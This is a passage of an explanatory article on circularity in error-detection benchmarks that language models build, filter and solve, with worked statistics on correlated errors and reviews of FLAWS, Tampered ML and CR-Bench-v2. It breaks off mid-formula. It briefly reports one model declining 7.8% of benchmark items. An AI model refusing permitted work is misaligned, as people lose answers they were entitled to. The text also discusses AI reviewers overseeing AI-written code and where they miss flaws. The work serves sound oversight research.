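# Circularity in oversight benchmarks that frontier models write, filter and solve

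## How models build and take tests of error detection

An error-detection benchmark is a standard test of how well an AI system finds mistakes in work such as computer programs, mathematical proofs or research papers. The results matter to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose output they cannot fully check themselves. One common proposal is to have AI systems do part of the checking, which helps only if they are good at it. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now build many of these benchmarks. One model inserts a mistake into a sound text, the same model or a closely related one judges whether the result is a fair test item, and models from the same few companies then take the test. A model's score depends partly on how well it finds mistakes and partly on how closely its weaknesses resemble those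 of the models that built the test.

Software development shows most clearly why models' error detection needs to be measured. Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to the shared program, but AI tools now write changes faster than people can read them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. While 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, which found no link between using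 AI review and having less trouble keeping up with reviews.

At the AI company Anthropic, an extreme case, the model Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that figure and adds that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A team of AI agents reviews nearly every proposed change at the company, though a person still has to approve it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, but this figure doesn't cover the bugs the agents missed. The only public figure on missed bugs comes from a retrospective analysis described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It concluded that the automated reviewer would have caught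 roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. Those bugs are a hard test, because each had already got past whatever checks existed at the time. Still, the two figures are compatible, since a reviewer can be right about nearly everything it flags while missing most of the bugs that later do damage.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of authors and committee members, in which respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49.4% of the responding committee members agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would likely have caught. Satisfaction surveys can't measure how much a reviewer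 misses, so the organisers also built a benchmark from published papers with deliberate alterations.

To count the errors a reviewer misses, someone must first know which errors the paper contains, and finding them takes a lot of work. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts. Some researchers started with papers that had been withdrawn by their authors, but withdrawal notes are often vague and may never name the error. Guijin Son and colleagues had people annotate real errors and collected 91 errors in 83 papers. Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah inserted 13 errors into papers by hand.

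Experts also disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals and let them discuss their disagreements in pairs. They kept only comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence and the two scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 comparisons. *TASTE* estimates that even on these, human researchers agree with the label only 77% of the time. With so few comparisons, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to rank most models.

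Planting flaws seems to avoid both problems. The builder takes a text that is probably sound, introduces an error, and records what changed and where. That record serves as the answer key, and a model can repeat the process thousands of times. Software testers have long used a similar method, seeding programs with known bugs and counting how many their tests catch. Planted flaws test only whether a model can tell good work from bad, not whether it can produce good work. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) credits William Saunders and colleagues with formalising the gap between these two abilities for language models in a 2022 paper on self-critiquing models.

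However, the builder knows for certain only that the text was changed, and where. It is a matter of judgement whether the change made the text wrong, whether the rest of it was right, and whether a careful reader could notice the difference. In an automated benchmark, models make most of these judgements.

### Roles and measures

Four roles recur in these benchmarks. The inserter is a model that writes a flaw into a sound text. The validator is a model that decides whether the item is good enough to enter the benchmark, for instance whether the flaw is real, whether it is hard enough, and whether the edit reads naturally. The verifier is the model that takes the test. The grader, a model or a mechanical rule, decides whether the verifier's answer matches the recorded flaw. In the benchmarks below, a single model usually holds several of these roles.

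A verifier's recall is the share of flawed items in which it finds the flaw, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it calls flawed. If a verifier finds the bug in 30 of 50 flawed programs and reports a bug in 10 of 50 sound ones, its recall is 60% and its false alarm rate is 20%. Both measures are necessary because a verifier that calls everything flawed has perfect recall.

Recall and the false alarm rate are not enough to determine how far a user should trust a single warning, because that also depends on how common flaws are. On the test above, 30 of the 40 warnings are right. If the same verifier checks 1,000 programs of which only 50 contain bugs, it raises 30 correct warnings and 190 wrong ones, so about one warning in seven is right. Anthropic's figure of under 1% incorrect findings is a share of warnings, not a recall or a false alarm rate. The figure of one third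 for incident bugs is a recall.

### What makes a pipeline circular

A benchmark pipeline is circular when the model that decides which items enter the test, or which answers earn credit, tends to make mistakes on the same items as the verifier. The clearest case is one model filling both roles. A weaker case is two models of the same family, such as two versions of Claude, which one company trains with overlapping data and methods. Two models from rival companies also make a pipeline circular if they miss the same flaws more often than they would by chance.

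Error correlation, written φ (phi), puts a number on this. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of items that two judges get right, and *p*₁₂ the share that both get right. Then

φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ).

If the judges succeed and fail independently, *p*₁₂ equals *p*₁*p*₂ and φ is 0. If they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, φ is 1.

To see how φ affects a score, suppose a validator and a verifier each find 70% of a large set of flaws, so the verifier's true recall is 70%. The validator then filters the set. A confirmation filter keeps only the flaws the validator finds, while a difficulty filter, in its strictest form, keeps only the flaws the validator misses.

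| Error correlation between validator and verifier | Measured recall after a confirmation filter | Measured recall after a strict difficulty filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 35% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Neither filter biases the measurement when errors are unrelated, but when they are correlated, the same verifier looks far better or far worse than it is, depending on which filter the builder chose. Real filters are less strict than these, and real pipelines often apply both kinds, so the biases may partly cancel, though they won't necessarily cancel exactly.

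The benchmark depends on the model that inserts flaws even before any filter runs, because it can contain only the kinds of flaw that model can produce. Mechanical steps, such as comparing two strings of words or converting a source file into a PDF, don't add this kind of dependence. The programs that run them can fail, but they have no blind spots about scientific reasoning that a verifier could share.

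A second run of the same model in a new conversation has no memory of writing the flaw, so it cannot recall the answer. But it has the same training, and therefore the same systematic weaknesses. Taking a majority vote over several runs has the same limit, because voting averages out random errors but does not remove systematic ones.

### FLAWS

FLAWS, which Xi and colleagues released in November 2025, tests whether a model can find one planted error in a complete research paper. They began with 623 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that had first appeared online after January 2025. Acceptance at the conference gave some assurance of quality, and the late date reduced the chance that a model had seen the papers in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5 separately worked through all 623 papers to plant errors. The team used two models so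 that the benchmark would not depend on the tendencies of one.

First, a model reads the source text of a paper and lists the paper's main falsifiable claims. For each claim, the inserter then writes one error that undermines it. The instructions ask for a conceptual mistake that a real author might make. The error should be consistent with the surrounding text and detectable from the paper alone, but a master's student who had not read the paper in depth should not easily spot it. The inserter may change several passages to produce a single error. It returns the original wording, the new wording and an explanation of what is wrong.

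One example comes from a paper on collusion rings, groups of reviewers who bid to review each other's submissions. In the original, a reviewer's bid on a paper doubles the score that decides who reviews it. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the formula so that a bid only adds 0.1. The new formula looks ordinary, but colluders could hardly steer the assignment with such a small bonus, so the paper's finding that they get up to 30% of their target papers no longer follows from its method.

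GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors in this way, about fifteen per paper, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025. Most did not survive.

| Step | What decides | GPT 5 errors left | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors written | The inserter | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| Validity check | New run of the inserter | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| Predicted difficulty | New run of the inserter | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| Placing the edit in the source | Text-matching rule | 1,358 | 2,971 |
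| Attempted detection | New run of the inserter, scored by a text-matching rule | 632 | 1,560 |
| Producing a PDF | Typesetting software | 468 | 1,287 |
| One error per paper | Random draw | 265 | 448 |

In the validity check, a new run of the inserter sees the claim, the edit, the explanation and the paper. It rejects the item if the new wording announces its own error, merely points to a weakness the paper already had, or introduces no real oversight. This check removed about one error in two hundred from each set. A rejection rate that low has two possible readings. Perhaps nearly all the errors were valid, or perhaps the model could not recognise its own invalid ones, and the count by itself cannot separate the two. (Human annotators later rejected somewhat more, between 3% and 10% of a sample.)

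Two easiness filters follow. In the predicted-difficulty filter, a new run of the inserter reads the error and its explanation, and estimates whether a language model reviewing the paper would find the error more than about 20% of the time. If so, the error is discarded. Nobody tests the estimate at that point. GPT 5 discarded 81% of its remaining errors here and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 16%, so either the two models rated the difficulty of their own errors very differently or they wrote errors of very different difficulty.

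The other easiness filter is an actual attempt to find the error. The pipeline puts the error into the paper, and a new run of the inserter lists every passage that the error has made wrong, since a change in one formula can falsify a sentence ten pages later. Another new run then reads the altered paper and looks for the error. Unlike the eventual test-takers, it is told that someone has broken a claim by modifying the text. If it succeeds, the pipeline discards the error.

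These two filters removed 8,109 of the 8,686 errors that GPT 5 wrote and the pipeline then dropped, because GPT 5 either expected the error to be easy or found it. That is 93% of the dropped errors, against 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT 5 half of FLAWS therefore consists largely of errors that GPT 5 expected to be hard and then failed to find. By the definition above, it is strongly circular when GPT 5 takes the test, and circular to some unknown degree for any model whose mistakes correlate with those of GPT 5.

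Five verifiers took the finished test of 713 papers: the two inserters, plus Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Each received the PDF and could return up to ten excerpts, ranked by seriousness. The excerpts had a maximum length so that no model could earn credit by quoting the whole paper. An excerpt earned credit if it passed either of two checks. The first counted the words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the excerpt into one of the recorded passages, divided that count by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1 to give a similarity score, which had to exceed 0.5. In the second, a run of the inserter judged whether the excerpt and the recorded passage were the same.

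The collusion paper shows why it helps to have both the rule and the model grader. Grok 4 returned seven excerpts, and the sixth quoted the altered formula. The rule gave that excerpt a similarity score of 0.62 and counted it as a hit, while the model grader marked all seven as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the error, returned four excerpts and missed the error.

GPT 5 performed best overall, with a hit among its ten excerpts for 39.1% of papers. Xi and colleagues recognized the risk of letting a model take a test it had written, so they excluded every pairing of a model with errors it had written when they fitted their final ranking. This removes the most direct form of circularity from the ranking, but it does not address correlated errors between different models or change the filters. FLAWS also contains no unaltered papers, so its results measure a kind of recall but give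 no false alarm rate.

### Tampered ML

Tampered ML, from October 2026, tests a different skill. The verifier reads two short experiment designs and chooses the sounder one. One describes an experiment from a published machine learning paper, and the other is the same design with one methodological flaw. Most of the team work at Anthropic or belong to its fellows programme, and every model used to build the benchmark is a Claude model.

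| Stage | Model | What the model does or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of papers | Sonnet 4.6 | Does the paper contain at least two well-specified experiments? |
| Extraction | Opus 4.6 | Lists the facts of one experiment from the paper |
| Faithfulness gates | Opus 4.6, several runs with a majority vote | Do the facts match the paper, and does the written design match the facts? |
| Clarity gate | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Does the original design make sense on its own? |
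| Insertion | Opus 4.6 | Plans one flaw, then edits the design |
| Divergence gate | Opus 4.6 | Does the edit really depart from the paper, or does it match another variant there? |
| Non-equivalence gate | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Would the edit change the experiment that someone would run? |
| Detectability gate | Opus 4.6 | Can a reader find the flaw without the source paper? |
| Leakage gate | Sonnet 4.6 | Does the wording give away which design is the altered one? |

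The papers come from the oral and spotlight presentations, roughly the most highly rated work, at three leading machine learning conferences between 2024 and 2026. For each chosen experiment, Opus 4.6 first draws up a structured list of facts about the setup, data, procedure, metrics and controls. It marks any detail the paper leaves out as unspecified, so that it does not guess, and then turns the list into prose. Without this precaution, a careless rewrite could introduce a flaw into the design that is meant to be sound.

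Insertion also takes two steps. Opus 4.6 first chooses a flaw using the list of facts, then edits the prose to introduce it. Ebadian and colleagues separate the steps to keep the change methodological rather than stylistic. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text. The most common flaw, found in about a fifth of the items, is a confounded comparison, in which the altered experiment changes something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which caused the result. Others include unfair comparisons, measures that do not fit the claim, and data leakage, such as tuning a system on data later used to test it.

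A candidate that fails a gate gets one repair or retry, and the pipeline discards it if it fails again. A difficulty filter then removes items that a subset of models solve. Ebadian and colleagues do not name the models in that subset. They stress that the filter only removes easy items and does not judge validity. This leaves 1,858 items from 981 papers.

The gates are sensible, and several target known weaknesses of synthetic tests, but none directly checks whether the altered experiment is worse. The non-equivalence gate checks whether it is different, and the detectability gate assumes the flaw exists and checks whether a reader could find it. The belief that the change does damage comes from the inserter's plan. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that using models both to write and to judge the items brings "the risk that model errors shape the benchmark",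 particularly because models "may misjudge the severity of methodological flaws". They estimate from a human audit that 86% of the items are valid, and they say the gates and the audit reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

Scoring needs no model, because the verifier answers A or B and a key records which is the original. Language models often choose an option because of its position, so the verifier sees every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. Ebadian and colleagues report two scores. Per-order accuracy counts each presentation separately, so guessing scores 50%. Both-orders accuracy counts a pair as correct only when the verifier picks the original both times, so guessing scores 25% and always picking the first design scores 0%.

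Two Claude models scored highest of the 22 tested. Opus 5 answered 77.9% of the items correctly in both orders. Fable 5's headline score was about the same, but it declined to answer 7.8% of the items, and the score uses Opus 5's answers for those. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the items it answered in both orders, and 73.5% with refusals counted as errors. When each order was scored separately, both models scored between 86% and 88%.

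Opus 4.6, which inserted the flaws, was much worse than the leading models at detecting them. It chose the original design in about 66% of presentations, but in both orders for only 43% of items. It was right in exactly one order on 871 items (47%) and preferred the flawed design both times on about one item in ten, so its choice depended on the order far more often than it was consistently wrong. In one such reversal in the transcripts, a model objected to an altered design for leaving failed cases out of a win rate when it read the original first, but praised the same omission when it read the original second.

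Opus 4.6's low score is evidence against the simplest worry about circular tests, that a model will do well on a test it wrote. Opus 4.6 had its own plan for the flaw during construction, but as a verifier it had only the two texts and had to judge which was sounder, which is evidently harder. However, if it was also one of the models that filtered items for difficulty, the benchmark had already lost items that Opus 4.6 could solve, and that alone would make its score low.

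The same uncertainty applies to the top-ranked verifiers. Nine of the 22 verifiers are Claude models, and the top two belong to the same family as every model that built the test. They are also newer than all of those models, so greater ability could explain their lead. To tell whether the lead comes from ability or from the shared family, someone would have to rerun the pipeline with an inserter and validators from another family and see whether the ranking changed.

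A pairwise score also overstates a verifier's ability for a reason unrelated to model family. In practice, a reviewer gets one proposal, with no sound version beside it to show where to look. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design alone, from 0 to 100, and checked whether the original received the higher score. Every model did worse than in the pairwise format, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 still led, with 68.8% against a chance level of 50%. The two formats agreed only weakly on which items a given model could solve, with rank correlations between 0.17 and 0.26, so which flaws a model can find depends a good deal on the test format.

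## Keeping only the flaws that a second model confirms

An inserter sometimes makes an edit that breaks nothing. If the edited item enters the benchmark, a verifier that correctly finds no flaw in it loses a point. Builders keep such items out with confirmation filters, such as the detectability gate in Tampered ML.

The filter discards real flaws that the validator misses, which inflates the measured recall of any verifier with similar weaknesses. This can happen even without self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, because the verifier only needs to miss the same flaws as the validator.

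### How far the filter raises recall

Suppose that every candidate flaw is real and that a careful reader could find it, so that an ideal filter would remove nothing. Let p_V be the share of flaws that the validator finds, p_T the share that the verifier finds, and p_TV the share that both find. The filter keeps a share p_V of the flaws, and on these the verifier's recall is p_TV / p_V. Rearranging the definition of error correlation, φ, gives

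p_TV = p_T · p_V + φ √( p_T(1 − p_T) · p_V(1 − p_V) ).

Dividing both sides by p_V gives the recall that the benchmark reports:

recall on kept flaws = p_T + φ √( p_T(1 − p_T)(1 − p_V) / p_V ).

Here p_T is the verifier's true recall, and everything after the plus sign is bias. The bias disappears if the two models' errors are unrelated, or if the validator finds every flaw.

Take 1,000 flaws, of which the validator and the verifier each find 600.

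| Error correlation (φ) | Flaws both find | Recall on the 600 kept flaws | Recall on the 400 discarded flaws | Flaws both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 60% | 60% | 160 |
| 0.34 | 442 | 74% | 40% | 242 |
| 0.53 | 487 | 81% | 28% | 287 |

The verifier finds 60% of the flaws in every row, but its benchmark score ranges from 60% to 81%. The difference comes from the flaws that both models miss (last column), all of which the filter deletes. The models would both miss 160 flaws by chance alone, but they both miss 287 at a correlation of 0.53.

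The correlations in the table come from product labelling. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different companies judge whether a product description supports a stated attribute, for instance that a laptop stand is silver. Each model judged 12,726 products under three prompts. The average error correlation was 0.34 between different models and 0.53 between two prompts to the same model. The higher figure applies when the validator and the model taking the test are the same model with different prompts; a sibling model from the same company might behave differently. Labelling products is also a different task from finding flaws, so the table illustrates the size of the effect at realistic correlations but doesn't estimate it for any particular error-detection benchmark.

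A bias of this size can change a ranking. In the example, the validator's own model scores 81% with a true recall of 60%. A verifier from another company would need a true recall of about 68% to get the same score.

The bias also depends on how much the validator rejects. If the validator finds only 30% of the flaws, a verifier with a true recall of 60% and a correlation of 0.34 with the validator has a measured recall of 85%. A validator that rejects few flaws can inflate recall only slightly, because measured recall can't exceed true recall divided by the share of flaws the validator keeps (p_T / p_V). The validity check in FLAWS removed only about one error in 200, so it can't have raised any verifier's recall by more than about half a percent of its value, however similar the models are.

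If the builder applies the filter only to flawed items, the verifier appears to catch more flaws while its false alarm rate stays the same.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of φ. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. φ averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of models and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

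Kohli converts the average into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey sampling. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ̄,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄).

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated and as one vote if their errors are identical. When the average correlation between their errors (φ̄) is 0.391, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the formula levels off at 1/φ̄, about 2.6 here. The 21 combinations of model and prompt in SynthAVE also count as about 2.6 votes.

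This matters to a builder who hopes that a panel of validators will have fewer blind spots than a single one. All nine of Kohli's judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Suppose the items were planted flaws and the builder kept only those that the whole panel got right. Each of the nine models would then score 100% on the finished benchmark, although their true average is about 68%. If the builder instead kept every item that at least one judge got right, 949 items would remain and the average score would rise only to about 71%. So the voting rule matters far more than the number of judges. (The 51 items that everyone got wrong aren't all blind spots. Of these, 36 come from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, so some of the official answers are doubtful.)

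Choosing a validator from another company helps less than one might expect. Kohli's panel included two models from OpenAI and two from Meta. The correlation within each of these pairs was about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 reduces measured recall from about 77% to about 76%. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, two same-company pairs are too few to be conclusive, and the gap was wider, at 0.11, on a second task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation on the sentence task to 0.46.

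Larger surveys also find that the company matters somewhat and that ability matters more. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 42% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

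Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which pairs of models agree most. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points, more than twice the effect of a shared company.

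These percentages can't replace φ in the formula above because they measure how often the models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could fail on unrelated sets of questions and still choose the same tempting option whenever both failed. Random choice is also an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers attract nearly everyone.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and this time correlated the errors themselves, meaning the gaps between each model's rating and a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of that comes from the measurement, because subtracting the same human rating from both models' ratings makes any oddity in the human rating look like a mistake that the models share.

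CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, combines both aspects of similarity in one number. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it for multiple-choice questions, and it takes the form

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, added up over all the options. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the right answer an average probability of 60% on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3,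 or about 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 would then give a CAPA of about 0.32.

CAPA has two advantages over φ as a general measure of similarity. It takes the models' confidence into account, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, while φ treats them as the same outcome. But φ is the right measure for a confirmation filter, because whether the filter keeps an item depends only on whether the validator finds the flaw.

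Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared each model only with models from other developers, so that copies and closely related models would not drive the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that trend has continued, today's leading models share more blind spots than the older, weaker models in these studies. The correlations may not hold for a verifier that reads a whole paper for errors, because it can go wrong in many more ways than a model doing the tasks in these studies, which all have a short list of possible answers.

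### Hard flaws and shared blind spots

Two models can miss the same flaw because their training left them with the same gap, or because the flaw is hard to find. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s when they considered N-version programming, which runs several independently written programs side by side and lets them vote. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

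Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write which fail on *x*. Two programs chosen at random from that population both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

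mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be the square of the mean difficulty. The actual rate is higher by the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Either coin alone lands tails half the time, but the chance of two tails is 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

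The same arithmetic applies to flaws. Suppose half the flaws in a set are easy and half are hard, and any model finds each easy flaw with probability 0.9 and each hard one with probability 0.3. Each model's recall is then 60%. The variance of these probabilities is 0.09, and dividing it by 0.6 × 0.4 gives an error correlation of 0.375. Differences in difficulty alone produce this correlation, which is close to the averages in SynthAVE and in Kohli's study.

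Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by human programmers fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program then ran on the same million random inputs. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected under their model of independent failures.

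Some of these joint failures came from plain misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that difficulty may also explain joint failures, since the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. They add that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

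Knight and Leveson required every program to pass 200 test cases before it entered their study. They generated a different set of cases for each program because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. An AI benchmark with a single validator lacks this protection, since the same model has to confirm every flaw.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI, using the original specification and varying the model, the agent software and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs they produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had judged that ambiguity in the same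 specification caused none of the common faults they studied. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

If it's debatable whether an edit is a mistake, there may be good reason for several verifiers not to flag it, and a confirmation filter should remove it from the benchmark.

The formula for measured recall contains only φ, so the average bias is the same whether the correlation comes from difficulty or from training, but the effect on the ranking can differ. If the correlation comes from difficulty, the filter removes hard flaws and raises every verifier's score, including the scores of verifiers that have nothing in common with the validator. Scores are then too high, but the ranking may stay the same. If the correlation comes from shared training, the verifiers most like the validator gain most, and the ranking changes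 as well. Replacing the validator with a model from another company can reduce the bias from training, but not the bias from difficulty. In the worked example, this would lower the score of the validator's own model from 81% to 74%, which is still 14 points too high.

Kohli tried to separate the two causes by using disagreement among people as a measure of difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed on them, then shuffled each model's errors among the items within each group. This preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the models. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060. Finer groups explain somewhat more of the original correlation, but difficulty still leaves most of it unexplained. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

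On this evidence, items that people find hard don't explain most of the correlation, though items that models find hard still could. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ always describes a particular population. If models are the only population considered, a flaw that nearly every current model misses is just a difficult flaw. It can be recognised as a shared blind spot only when another population, such as human experts, finds it easily. A builder who can consult only models can therefore measure φ, but can't tell whether the correlation comes from difficult flaws or shared blind spots.

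### CR-Bench-v2

A confirmation filter can bias a benchmark even when nobody planted the flaws. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench-v2*, a test of code review, from real bugs. They started with SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in open-source Python projects and the changes that fixed them. For each bug, they looked for the earlier change that introduced it. The verifier reviews that earlier change, and the test is whether any of its comments identify the bug.

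Before tracing a bug to its origin, the pipeline uses Claude Opus 4.5 to label it "preventable" or "unpreventable", depending on whether more careful review might have prevented it. The model bases this label on the description of the problem and the fix. The pipeline then uses version-control records to find which earlier changes last touched the affected lines, and keeps the bug only if there is exactly one such change. Together these steps reduced the full collection from 2,294 bugs to 584, and a human-checked subset from 500 to 174.

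This validator's task is easier than that of the one in the formula, because it is told what the bug was and doesn't have to find it. It isn't shown the change that the verifier will review, because the pipeline hasn't identified that change yet. The instructions also class new features, refactoring, documentation and performance improvements as "unpreventable", so the filter partly serves to remove items that aren't bugs. Its decisions probably correlate less with a verifier's hits and misses than the results of an unaided search by the same model would. However, Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude bugs that a human reviewer could catch.

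Pereira and colleagues reduced the risk further by choosing not to test Claude Opus 4.5, so no verifier was tested on a benchmark it had filtered. They tested two OpenAI models from the GPT-5 series, an open-weight model from OpenAI and one from Google, each with and without a round of self-criticism. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product whose underlying model isn't public.

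The best systems found about a third of the bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found 8%. The filter could still have raised these figures, because models from different companies also make similar mistakes. If the filter kept 60% of the real bugs and its decisions had a correlation of 0.34 with a verifier's success, a measured recall of 33% would correspond to a true recall of about 22%. The 60% and the 0.34 are assumptions, but the calculation shows that the bias can be large relative to a low score. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use AI reviewers to assist people and not as the only safeguard, and the case for that advice is stronger if the filter inflated the scores.

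### Whether an undetectable flaw is a fair item

Benchmark builders have a good reply to this criticism. No reviewer could find a flaw that nothing in the material reveals, so counting it as a miss does not help measure the verifier's ability. Pereira and colleagues filter for this reason, aiming to remove bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with outside context.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 flaws cannot be detected from the text and that a verifier finds 600 of the other 800. Its recall over all the flaws is 60%. If a validator confirms exactly the 800 detectable flaws, the measured recall rises to 75%, which is a fairer description of the verifier's ability. The φ between validator and verifier is then 0.61, higher than anything in the worked example, although the only flaws both miss are those that nobody could detect. A rise in recall after filtering may therefore be a correction,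 a bias or some of each.

The reply holds only if the validator rejects an item because the evidence is missing, not because it doesn't understand the evidence. Showing the validator the answer helps to distinguish these cases, since a model can often recognise a mistake that it would not have found. But recognising a mistake also takes knowledge. A validator that, like Knight and Leveson's four programmers, treated comparing cosines as equivalent to comparing angles might still see no flaw when given the correct explanation.

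Whether to leave out flaws that no reader could detect also depends on what the score is for. Someone comparing the skill of two verifiers can reasonably exclude them. But a company deciding whether to let an AI reviewer approve changes on its own needs to know how many bugs will get through, including those that only outside context would reveal, since they do just as much damage as any others.

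Builders can check the filter by giving verifiers the items with discarded flaws, without hints. If a verifier correctly explains the flaw, the flaw was detectable and the validator was wrong to drop it. In the worked example, a verifier with an error correlation of 0.34 would find 40% of the discarded flaws. This check can't reveal flaws that every available model misses, so builders need people for those.

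SynthAVE gives an idea of how much a filter might throw away. A model-based process generated the product labels, and a panel of the seven models, each under three prompts, voted on them. Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label without human review when the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert who rechecked 400 of these labels overturned 3%. The 1,416 disputed items went to an expert, who upheld the original label for about a third of them. A filter that kept only what the panel confirmed would have deleted these roughly 470 correctly labelled items, all of which the panel's majority got wrong.

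## Keeping only the flaws that models miss

If models find nearly every flaw in a new benchmark, their scores are all too close to 100% to show which model is better. Builders therefore often apply a difficulty filter, which drops the flaws that one or more models find. Both FLAWS and Tampered ML use one. The filter lowers the scores of the filtering models and of verifiers that resemble them. It also raises the share of invalid items, because no model can find a flaw that doesn't exist.

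### How far the filter lowers recall

In the strictest version, one model reads every candidate and the builder keeps only the flaws it misses. Let p_F be the share of flaws that the filtering model finds, p_T the verifier's true recall, and p_TF the share that both find. The filter keeps a share 1 − p_F of the flaws, and the verifier finds p_T − p_TF of them. Dividing the second by the first, and writing p_TF in terms of the error correlation φ as before, gives

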